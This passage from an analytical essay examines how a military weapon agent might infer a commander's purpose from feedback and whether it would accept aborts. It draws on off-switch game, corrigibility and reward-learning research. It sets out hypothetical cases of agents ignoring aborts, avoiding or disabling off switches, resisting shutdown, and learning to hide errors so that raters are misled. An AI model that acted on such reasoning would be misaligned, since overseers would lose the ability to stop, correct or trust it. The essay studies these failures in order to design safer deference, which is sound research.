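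Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. How much the agent learns from approval therefore depends on what the commander expected. Suppose the agent destroys the bridge after the column has turned back, and the commander approves. If the commander had expected the agent to leave the bridge alone, then with β at 5 the approval has a probability of 0.119 under purpose D and 0.993 under purpose B, and the posterior for B rises from 0.5 to 0.893. If the commander had expected the demolition, the actual and expected runs are the same, so approval has a probability of 0.5 under either purpose and the agent learns nothing from it.

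Corrections are ambiguous in a different way, because the commander's reason for them is unclear. When someone pushes a robot arm, the method finds the path through the corrected position that is closest to the original path, and treats it as the one the person wanted. A commander who steers a drone away from the bridge may want to keep the bridge intact, or may only dislike the route.

A comment can settle this, and it can also add facts missing from the replay, such as the local population's need for the bridge. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) describes MEMO, a system that stores such remarks for reuse. Twenty people watched a simulated robot attempt 20 tasks and could interrupt at any time in their own words. A language model paraphrased each remark and filed it under the action, the objects and the scene, and the robot tried that step again. If a weapon agent's labels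 for "leave the bridge alone" included "destroy" and "bridge" but not the fact that the column had gone, the agent could apply the remark when the column was still coming.

Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues do with separate rewards, but give each kind of feedback its own β. Multiplying assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent, which seems doubtful if a commander misread the situation once and then gave ten verdicts based on that mistake. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with the wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. Their formula covers switching the robot off, so an abort can also count as evidence of the purpose.

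### One comparison in the bridge example

For two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(run 1 preferred) = exp(β × R₁) / [exp(β × R₁) + exp(β × R₂)]

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two runs under the objective in question. Only the difference between them affects the result.

Suppose the commander watches two runs in which the column turned back. The agent destroyed the bridge in one and left it standing in the other, and the commander prefers the second. Under D, the intact bridge is worth 1 and the needless demolition 0.6, so with β at 5 this preference has a probability of 0.881. Under B, the intact bridge is worth nothing and the demolition 1, so the probability is only 0.0067. Bayes' rule gives

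P(D | preference) = 0.5 × 0.881 / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.0067) = 0.9925

This is far above the 0.71 at which sparing the bridge becomes the better choice. Even if the agent had wrongly taken the wording of the bare order as evidence for B and lowered its probability of D to 0.182, the comparison would raise it to 0.967.

Real verdicts are noisier than this. A β of 5 means the commander almost never prefers the worse run when the difference is large. But people lose concentration, look at the wrong part of the screen or press the wrong key, and pressing the wrong key is about as likely whether the difference is large or small. The table shows what happens if the commander answers at random one time in ten and, separately, if β is 1.

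| Assumption about the commander | P(prefers intact) under D | Same, under B | Posterior for D, from 0.5 | Same, from 0.182 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 0.881 | 0.0067 | 0.9925 | 0.967 |
| β = 5, one answer in ten random | 0.843 | 0.056 | 0.938 | 0.770 |
| β = 1 | 0.599 | 0.269 | 0.690 | 0.331 |

In the last row, a single comparison is not enough to make the agent spare the bridge, even when it starts from even odds. But with an infinite β, one preference for the intact bridge would rule out B completely. If the commander expressed that preference by mistake, no later evidence could correct the agent's conclusion.

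Most systems train a neural network to give each run a reward, adjusting it until the Bradley–Terry formula predicts people's choices as well as possible, rather than computing a posterior over a short list of purposes. A weapon agent could train on the network's output. With unlimited comparisons from someone who sees everything and chooses as the formula assumes, the network would recover the worth of every possible run up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. But the network usually gives a single reward for each run with no measure of uncertainty, and a learned reward can fail when an agent optimises it too hard.

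### Training an agent by watching it

Army researchers have mostly studied feedback in which a person rates the agent while it acts. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people trained agents this way to play the Atari game Bowling. Three of the paper's four authors worked at the US Army Research Laboratory.

Each trainer played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, typically giving around a thousand ratings. A neural network learned to predict the ratings, and the agent always took the action with the highest predicted rating. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the training applied each rating to what the agent had done 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier.

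On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes. By the end, six of the nine trainers had an agent that played better than they did. This is encouraging because people can usefully judge behaviour they couldn't produce themselves. But everyone in a bowling game wants to knock down pins, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether feedback can recover a purpose that people might disagree about.

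The trainers also tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, usually two to four seconds after the important action. A four-second window covers that delay in bowling, but in a military simulation it may take hours to tell whether a demolition was needed. The same window would then assign the feedback to some unrelated action.

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study, with a co-author and funding from the Army Research Laboratory. Fifty adults with no training in the tasks rated agents in Bowling and two maze games, one about finding treasure and one about catching a hider. They gave continuous ratings by moving a mouse over a scale instead of pressing a key. The agent's reward was that rating plus the game's own reward. A second network learned to imitate each person's ratings and took over the rating after ten minutes.

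In the maze games, adding human ratings to the learning method raised the success rate by up to 30 percent. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. The maze games already gave ten points for reaching the target and took one away for each step, so the ratings helped the agent learn a known objective faster but didn't supply a missing one.

People differed a lot as trainers. Those who scored higher on six short cognitive tests, especially two about rotating and fitting shapes, tended to produce better agents. The strength of this link is unclear because the paper reports a correlation of 7.522 between test rank and agent performance, and a correlation can't exceed 1. If the link holds for officers, the quality of a weapon agent's reward could depend partly on its commander's spatial skills.

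Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the same ratings in *Pref-GUIDE* and found that people often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They suggest that trainers reward an agent early on for trying things and later expect results. This fits the idea that people judge against their expectations, and the inconsistency is a problem for any method that takes each score literally.

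To fix this, they compare scores only within short periods. Each group of ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, gives 45 pairs, and the method treats a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5 percent of the scale. It then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to the pairs. This beat the original method in all three games with the 15 trainers who did best on the cognitive tests, but did slightly worse in the treasure game with all 50 trainers.

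A second version trains a separate reward model for each person, then has all 50 models vote on every pair. It did best overall, and in both maze games it beat a reward that experts had written by hand. Voting works here because everybody wanted the agent to find the treasure, so most of the disagreement was error. Officers may disagree because they want different things. If 30 out of 50 preferred the intact bridge, the vote would be 0.6, and an agent trained on the result would spare the bridge every time, even if the commander who gave the order was among the other 20.

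Five-second comparisons also can't show whether an operation reached its end state. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a human study that used clips of up to 200 steps because 50 steps were too short to judge behaviour properly. Much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder, because the network has to infer which part of the clip led to the rating. A commander's verdict on a whole operation is an extreme case of this problem.

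In the newest work, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared two groups of people moving around a robot in virtual reality. One group gave feedback when the system asked, and the other gave it whenever they chose. The second group's feedback was a better guide to how safe they felt, as measured by a questionnaire afterwards. This favours letting commanders speak up when something bothers them. But the agent must then interpret silence, since a commander who says nothing may be satisfied or may be busy with something else.

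Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 studies of robots that learned from human feedback. Half were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, and the participants in the larger studies didn't represent the people who would use the robots. We can't infer from these studies how well experienced officers would do.

### Matching a particular decision-maker

An agent might need less feedback if it already had a model of how its commander tends to decide. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment that tries to match algorithms to the attributes of individual human decision-makers. The programme focuses mainly on medical triage, where experts often disagree about whom to treat first.

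*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios for measuring this kind of match. The researchers used earlier literature and interviews with triage experts to choose six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Each scenario has several possible decisions, which the researchers labelled as high or low on an attribute. A language model receives a target, such as high risk aversion, and succeeds if it picks the decision with the matching label.

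Other researchers have built on the same data. *ALIGN* (2025) uses prompts to steer language models towards an attribute and compares them with models that have no target. *DecisionFlow* (2025) has 12 targets, a high and a low version of each of the six attributes, and places the decisions in a military medical setting. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which DARPA supported as part of In the Moment, compares older AI methods with language models on a civilian problem.

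Alignment scores of this kind measure whether a model can act on an attribute it has already been given. A weapon agent would need something closer to the ability to infer a commander's attributes from past decisions, which these scores don't measure. The scenarios also generally test one attribute at a time, while a commander has to weigh several against each other.

Even so, a commander's attributes could indicate how bad a needless demolition would be, which orders seldom specify. If demolition loses c points under D, the agent should spare the bridge when the probability of D is above 1 / (1 + c). This threshold is 0.71 for a commander who would put the loss at 0.4, and 0.56 for one who cares more about damage and would put it at 0.8. If the probability of D is 0.6, the agent should destroy the bridge for the first commander and spare it for the second, though both gave the same order.

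### Verdicts based on a partial view

Commanders usually judge a run from a replay or a summary, and either can leave out something important. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed comparisons between runs that the rater sees only in part. They assume the rater considers what might have happened, given what was visible, and judges each run by its average worth over those possibilities. Standard training treats the verdict as if the rater had seen everything, so the agent learns to produce runs that look good.

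In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can hide error messages, so a log with no message could mean either that the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or that the agent never attempted it. If the rater doesn't suspect hiding, training favours an agent that hides its errors. In another, the rater dislikes long logs but suspects that a log with no message means the agent skipped the job. The agent may then learn to produce long logs just to prove it did the work.

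Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation. Raters overestimate the results of the agent's policy by more than they overestimate those of the best policy, so the agent's policy looks better to them. They call the second problem overjustification, in which the agent's policy makes raters underestimate its results by less than they do the best policy's, but doing so worsens those results. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that a trained policy that looks best to raters but isn't truly best must show at least one of the two problems relative to a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

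The bridge example can show both problems at once. Suppose the commander has purpose D and the column has turned back. The replay shows the bridge but not the road, so the commander thinks there is an even chance that the column was still coming.

| Run | True worth under D | Worth as it looks to the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge destroyed | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bridge left standing | 1 | 0.5 |

With β at 5, this commander prefers the needless demolition 82 percent of the time. An agent trained on this feedback would learn to destroy the bridge. Destroying it gives a worse outcome than sparing it, but makes the commander overestimate the result by 0.2.

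The verdict would also mislead an agent trying to infer the purpose. If the agent assumed the commander had seen the column leave, a preference for the demolition would raise the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.893. If it knew the road was out of view, the probability would rise only to 0.549, because commanders with either purpose would probably have given the same answer.

How much this matters depends on how well raters understand the agent. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy would make no systematic error, even without watching it. They consider this unrealistic, and real raters probably do worse than their formula assumes. They used simulated raters in very small problems, but they cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that language models develop similar deceptive behaviour when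 raters see only part of what happens or have too little time.

Modelling what the rater could see helps, though not always. In four toy cases where standard training failed, a method that accounted for the rater's partial view found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, several possible rewards would have fitted the rater's judgements equally well, even with unlimited comparisons.

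The remedy is simpler in a simulation, since the simulator tracks the column's position and can show it on the screen. The developer still has to realise that the road matters. A developer who thinks of the mission as "destroy the bridge" might well design a replay that shows the bridge and leaves out the road.

### Verdicts from someone who knows how it ended

A full replay creates a different problem, because the commander also learns how things turned out. Suppose a column that turns back has a one in ten chance of returning before dawn. Under D, leaving the bridge is worth 0.9 on average and destroying it 0.64, so sparing it is the right decision. But in one run out of ten the column returns and crosses, and a commander who has just watched that happen will almost certainly prefer the demolition. An agent that treated this preference as a judgement of the decision would move towards B,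 even though the commander's purpose was D.

Shattuck's battalion commanders made the opposite error when they approved answers that their subordinates had reached by luck.

In a simulation, the developer can pause the replay at the moment of decision and ask the commander what the agent should do next, or run the same decision forward many times and show the commander the spread of results. With β at 5, a commander with purpose D who judged by the average results would prefer sparing the bridge 79 percent of the time. This preference is weaker than the 88 percent in the original comparison, but the commander would be judging the decision on what the agent could have known.

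### How much of the commander's time this takes

Fifteen minutes was enough for Bowling, but a brigade operation has far more situations to judge, and each one takes longer to understand. Collecting enough human feedback can be impractical even for simple tasks. *CueLearner* (2025) presents a method designed for human feedback, but it used programs in place of people in every experiment except the final test on a real robot, because there were too many runs for human raters.

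Which situations the verdicts cover matters more than how many verdicts there are, because only runs in which the column turns back can separate D from B. Mindermann and colleagues chose questions by expected information gain. Jeon and colleagues propose that the robot choose the kind of feedback the same way, while accounting for how much of the person's time each kind takes. In their tests, demonstrations were the most useful at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later. A commander might therefore play through one scenario and then compare a few pairs of runs in which the likely purposes call for different actions.

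Staff officers could rate the routine runs, which would save the commander's time but bring back the problem of officers wanting different things. The commander would also need a way to check whether the feedback worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than whether users can tell if their feedback improved an agent. A commander who sees the retrained agent spare the bridge once can't tell whether it learned purpose D or just to leave bridges alone. They would have to watch another run in which the column is still coming, to see whether the agent spares the bridge then too.

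## Does an agent that is unsure of the purpose accept an abort?

An agent that is unsure of the purpose has a good reason to accept an abort, because a commander who stops a mission has probably judged that it no longer serves that purpose. This reason weakens as the agent becomes more confident in its reading of the order, and it can disappear if the agent expects some aborts to be mistakes. An abort arrives while the agent can still ignore it, whereas most of the verdicts in the last section came after a simulated run.

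### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action and has three choices:

- carry out the action at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it
- switch itself off
- tell the person what it plans to do and wait, so that the person can allow the action or switch the robot off

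The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its value. The robot gets the same payoff as the person, so the action is better for it than switching off only if U is positive.

The main theorem assumes a rational person, who allows the action if U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting is then never worse for the robot than its other two choices, and it is strictly better if U could turn out either positive or negative. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

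gain = min{ P(U > 0) × average benefit when U > 0, P(U < 0) × average harm when U < 0 }

The first quantity is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting immediately.

The theorem depends on the robot treating the switch as the person's judgement. If the robot treated it as a chance event, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices. If a military simulator issued aborts at random, a weapon agent would learn to treat them as chance events, so the aborts would have to come from a real or simulated commander who has a purpose.

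*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) examines three further assumptions: the game is played only once, the person is rational, and feedback is free. Freedman and Gleave find that minor changes to these can make an agent resist correction, although some agents may still come close enough to accepting it to avoid the worst outcomes.

### The bridge example with the column gone

Suppose the column has turned back and the agent is about to destroy the bridge. The commander's purpose is either D (stop this column) or B (have the bridge down regardless). If aborting is worth 0, going ahead is worth −0.4 under D and +1 under B. If the agent considers the two equally likely, acting at once is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Deferring to a commander who never errs is worth 0.5, because the commander allows the demolition under B and stops it under D.

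Now suppose the commander gives the wrong answer with probability ε under either purpose. Deferring is then worth

0.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × 0.4 × ε = 0.5 − 0.7ε

This is more than 0.3 only while ε is below 0.286. The limit falls quickly as the agent becomes surer of B.

| P(B) | Acting at once | Deferring to a commander who never errs | Deferring is better if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.286 |
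| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.043 |
| 0.99 | 0.986 | 0.99 | 0.004 |

An agent that gives B a probability of 0.9 therefore prefers to act alone if it expects the commander to be wrong one time in twenty.

The incentive to defer also depends on how much damage a mistake would do. If a needless demolition lost 1 point under D instead of 0.4, the limit at P(B) = 0.9 would rise from 0.043 to 0.1.

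Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the person's preferences should defer only if the person is rational. They also give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, U. A correction is any decision by the person that overrides the robot's best guess. The robot's gain from deferring to the person grows with its uncertainty and shrinks when the person's decisions depend little on U. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it.

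A designer could keep the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it keeps deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. A weapon agent has many possible actions, so making it accept aborts this way would make it much less useful.

### Listening to an abort and obeying it

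In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) makes a similar calculation for an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel room. The assistant treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely for the booking, so it is 90 percent sure that the user wants the room. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user always answers correctly. If more than about 1.2 percent of answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Answers can mislead because the line is noisy or because people sometimes misreport what they want, even to themselves.

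Neth also distinguishes deferring to a person's decision from learning what it is. In the off-switch game, the decision takes effect automatically. An agent that can instead hear the decision and then choose for itself has no reason to avoid hearing it, but may not follow it.

In the bridge example, suppose the agent gives B a probability of 0.9 and expects the commander to err one time in ten. An abort then has a probability of 0.1 under B and 0.9 under D, so the posterior for B is

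P(B | abort) = 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

At even odds, going ahead is still worth 0.3 more than stopping, so the agent would destroy the bridge even though the abort had made it much less confident. A developer who checked only whether the abort changed the agent's beliefs would miss this.

If the commander sometimes fails to abort a mission under D, the agent gains less by deferring but never does worse than by acting at once. Ignoring the commander can be the better choice only if the commander sends false aborts, which stop missions the commander wants. Under the choice formula from earlier sections, with β at 5, the commander sends a false abort only 0.7 percent of the time, because doing so would lose a full point, but misses a needed abort 12 percent of the time. The agent would then defer until its probability for B passed 0.98.

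That number is much more reassuring than the 0.043 in the table, but it comes from assuming that people rarely make serious mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, consider such assumptions typically unrealistic. They solve the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and find that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. A developer would still have to estimate these for real commanders.

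Neth's other objection is that some agents might not want to learn at all. The argument that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer to avoid information because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a real agent can't be certain of doing it. This seems a smaller problem for aborts than false signals are, since an agent can hardly avoid hearing an abort without avoiding the radio altogether. But designers sometimes want worst-case caution, and the Lavaland robots had it.

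### When the agent's model is wrong

So far, the agent's probabilities have been reasonable. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what a robot gains by using its own judgement, and what happens when its model of the person is wrong. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. The robot's autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns, on average, than one that follows every order.

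With a correct model, the best robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. It does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders, but only by disobeying. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders it would have chosen itself.

When the robot's model left out something the person cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient and did little lasting harm. The simulations used randomly generated preferences and orders, so they identify a risk but don't show how often it would arise with commanders.

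The bridge example omits an obvious feature, the local population's access across the river. Suppose the commander has purpose B but aborts after learning that people are about to flee across the bridge. An agent that considers only D and B must explain this abort as either a sign of D or a mistake. If it gave B a probability of 0.99 before the abort and expects one abort decision in a hundred to be wrong, it would consider a mistake as likely as not and go ahead.

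Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey every order for an initial period and check how many of those orders its model can explain. If the model explains too few, the robot keeps obeying. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the check depends on the same faulty model. A robot that can't distinguish two actions might think it is predicting the person's orders perfectly while always carrying out the worse of the two. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will pass the check and ignore every order to shut down.

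Carey's main example involves a programming error that reverses a sign in the agent's reward function in one case out of ten. Half of the faulty agents then take an action that loses 50 points, whatever the person orders. This happens 5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points. No run can earn more than 2 points, so the person loses points on average. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty agent expects the harmful action to be best under every objective it considers.

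A programmer could easily make the same mistake with the bridge by entering the penalty for a needless demolition as +0.4 instead of −0.4. Going ahead would then look better than stopping under both purposes. The agent would destroy the bridge even if an abort convinced it that the commander has purpose D. Being uncertain about the purpose doesn't protect against an error when every purpose on the agent's list contains it.

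Neth concludes more generally from cases like these that if a robot's deference depends on its prior, designers have to get the prior right, which is presumably as hard as writing the right reward. The off-switch game was attractive because designers can't be trusted to write the right reward, and a robot that always deferred would make up for their mistakes.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

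Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes a more general objection to relying on uncertainty. A person could tell the agent to shut down because they know something about its true goal that it doesn't. But the agent may do better by learning that goal from observing people and then pursuing it without their help. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason left to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which produced much of the work on deference through uncertainty.

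Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and decide for itself. A weapon agent does have other sources, including the wording of the order, past orders, and questions over the radio.

An agent can be certain of the commander's purpose and still be wrong. Its refusals to abort do no harm if it has learned the real purpose, but it may mistake a terse commander's silence for evidence of the wrong purpose. It will then become more certain with every order that comes without an explanation, so it will be least willing to accept an abort when it has collected the most misleading evidence.

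A better reply is that even if the agent knows the purpose perfectly, the commander may know something about the situation that the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent is certain that the purpose is B, but there is a 10 percent chance of something only the commander can see, such as a friendly patrol under the bridge, that would make the demolition worth −5. Acting at once is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, while deferring to a commander who never errs is worth 0.9. The gain of 0.5 is larger than it was when the agent had even odds on the purpose. This argument requires the agent to allow for the possibility that the commander can see something it can't.

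The agent may also know things that the commander doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyses games in which each side sees only part of the situation. If one side knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone without any loss. When each side has private information, the best joint policy sometimes has the AI act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

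In the paper's example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version is running. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code. It is 1.75 if the assistant asks only about code that could crash the computer and immediately runs code that does little harm when it fails, because the user then knows that any code they are asked about could cause a crash.

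A version of the bridge example works the same way. In it, only the agent can see whether the column is still coming, only the commander knows the purpose, and the odds are even on both.

| Policy | What a commander with purpose D does | Average gain over never destroying the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always asks, without reporting what it sees | Approves, since the demolition is worth 0.3 on average | 0.65 |
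| The agent destroys the bridge if the column is coming, and asks only if it has gone | Aborts, because being asked means the column has gone | 0.75 |
| The agent always asks and reports where the column is | Approves if the column is coming, aborts if it has gone | 0.75 |

The second policy does well only if the commander draws the right conclusion from being asked, which is a lot to expect of a busy commander. The third is safer and scores just as well. Garber and colleagues prove in general that an AI that can share everything it observes can always defer without doing worse. An agent that asks for a decision should therefore send what it observes along with the question.

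Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information, or letting the AI send more messages but not enough to share everything it knew, made the AI defer less often under the best joint policy. In one case, the average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33 once the user knew the exact version of her own system, but the assistant began running some code without asking. The payoff may not capture everything the person wants, which is a reason to care about deference even when giving it up raises the payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often these drops in deference occur in practice.

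### What an abort tells the agent

An abort can mean that the purpose has been met, that it has changed, or that the agent misread it from the start. Stopping is right in all three cases, so the agent can stop without knowing which one applies.

Suppose the bridge example has a third possible purpose, K, under which the commander now wants to keep the bridge, perhaps for the friendly force's own crossing. Under K, destroying the bridge is worth −1 compared with leaving it. Suppose also that the column has gone, and that the commander would abort 95 percent of the time under D or K but 5 percent of the time under B.

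| Purpose | Before the abort | After the abort | Worth of going ahead, column gone | Same, if the column returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: bridge down regardless | 0.70 | 0.11 | +1 | +1 |
| D: stop this column | 0.20 | 0.59 | −0.4 | +1 |
| K: keep the bridge | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1 | −1 |

Before the abort, going ahead was worth 0.52 on average. Afterwards it is worth about −0.43, so the agent stops. An abort is equally likely under D and K, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them, and D is still twice as probable as K.

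*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when a person's action is best under both their true goal and another goal, an agent may remain uncertain of the true goal even if it assumes the person never errs. A single abort can rule out only the purposes under which the commander wouldn't have sent it.

The reason for an abort affects what the agent does next. If the column turns back towards the bridge, going ahead is worth 0.11 + 0.59 − 0.30, or about 0.4. An agent that treated the abort only as evidence would resume the demolition without a new order, despite a 30 percent chance that the commander wants the bridge intact. An abort should therefore hold until the commander lifts it, and the agent can ask why in the meantime.

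### Making the abort binding

The alternative to relying on the agent's uncertainty to make it defer is a rule that it must stop when it receives an abort, whatever it infers about the purpose. This rule is a hard limit that the agent must follow as written.

Obeying every abort does worse than going ahead when the commander is wrong and the agent is right. Suppose the agent gives B a probability of 0.9 and the commander errs 5 percent of the time. If 0.9 is correct, obeying every abort is worth 0.853 on average, compared with 0.86 for going ahead at once, a loss of 0.007. If the agent is overconfident and the true probability is 0.5, obeying is worth 0.465 and going ahead only 0.3, a gain of 0.165. A developer who thought there was more than about a 4 percent chance of this overconfidence would do better to have the agent obey every abort. The chance is likely to be higher than that, because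 an agent can easily misread a bare order.

In Carey's example, the rule also repairs most of the damage from the reversed sign. The person first orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the agent disobeys. Working agents earn 1 point and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

But this holds only if the agent can't avoid the situation in which the switch works. When Carey added a way around that situation, the faulty agent took it, and the large losses returned. An agent that gets one point for destroying a bridge and nothing for an aborted run has the same incentive to put itself out of contact before anybody can recall it, and a rule about what to do on receiving an abort doesn't cover this.

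If shutting down earns a large reward, Carey's agent shuts itself down even when it is working properly, and achieves nothing. A more careful scheme gives the agent exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. That removes its reason to resist a shutdown command it has already received, but it will still avoid the switch if doing so brings even a trivial benefit.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, suggests this difficulty is quite general. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

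Changing how the agent learns may help it accept an abort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe how Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong treat a shutdown as a temporary change forced on the agent's policy. If interruptions are not too frequent, some learning methods can still find the policy they would have found without them. The agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, but it also learns nothing from them about the commander's purpose.

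Researchers also differ on where to put the switch. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) keeps it outside the function the agent learns. Carey argues for a small, simple module, ideally with verifiable code, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides the agent's actions. People need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the rest of the software all being correct. The agent must also have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage or avoid it.

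It makes sense for a weapon agent to follow a rule when deciding whether to stop, and to use inference to work out the purpose of its orders. Uncertainty about the purpose also gives the agent a reason to ask before anyone has thought of aborting, which a rule alone doesn't. In training, a developer could check that the agent keeps its link open as often when an abort is likely as when it is not.

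### Lost links and forged aborts

Neither kind of deference works if the abort never arrives. In the off-switch game, the person's decision not to press the switch counts as approval, but the agent can't infer what the commander wants from silence on a broken link. The agent then has only its own estimate to act on, and at even odds it would destroy the bridge.

Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the agent does when it has no contact. Anyone who can cut the link can prevent a recall if the agent carries on, or halt the mission if it stops. The agent can't settle this by inferring the order's purpose, because the answer depends on how much risk the commander will accept and which failure would be harder to undo.

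A few forged aborts, or just the expectation of them, could make the agent impossible to recall. Suppose the commander never errs, but an enemy sometimes sends a false abort when the commander wants the mission to continue. An agent that gives B a probability of 0.9 and expects a false abort in more than 4.4 percent of such cases would do better to ignore all aborts, including real ones.

An agent that obeys every abort will also obey a forged one. In principle, the agent can avoid this by checking whether the commander sent the abort, which it can do without considering the mission's purpose. If the abort passes the check, the agent doesn't need to judge whether it is wise. An agent that considers both questions together can end up rejecting a genuine abort as forged because it disagrees with the order.

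Stopping for a false abort is usually a less serious mistake than carrying out a demolition that should have been aborted, because the commander can often send the agent back but nobody can undo a demolition. Suppose a false abort only causes a delay, which loses 0.1 points instead of the full point. At P(B) = 0.9, deferring is then better at error rates below about 31 percent, up from 4.3 percent. If a delay would be as bad as failure, the threshold stays at 4.3 percent.

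## When is the inferred purpose wrong, and what should not be left to inference?

An agent can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still infer the wrong purpose, because the rule only compares the purposes on the agent's list, using whatever observation model its developers chose. The safest way to handle aborts was a hard limit. Whether other parts of an order also need hard limits depends on how inference goes wrong and what the agent might do as a result.

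### Goals and mistakes that look alike

Suppose a commander orders the bridge destroyed after the column has turned back. The purpose may have been B (have the bridge down regardless). It could also have been D (stop this column), if the commander hadn't heard that the column had gone or was too tired to think it through. The agent sees only the decision, which results from both the commander's goal and any mistakes in pursuing it.

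Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward from their planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Any reward fits any behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. For example, the choice formula from earlier sections depends only on β × V, so a commander with purpose B and a β of 5 behaves exactly like one who wants the reverse of B and has a β of −5, meaning someone who reliably picks the option they like less. Collecting more orders or verdicts would not distinguish these two commanders.

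Armstrong and Mindermann prove that when several explanations fit, the usual remedy of preferring the simplest doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and their planner just happens to produce this behaviour. They argue that the sensible explanation, with real goals and ordinary human failings, is probably more complicated because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour were mistakes.

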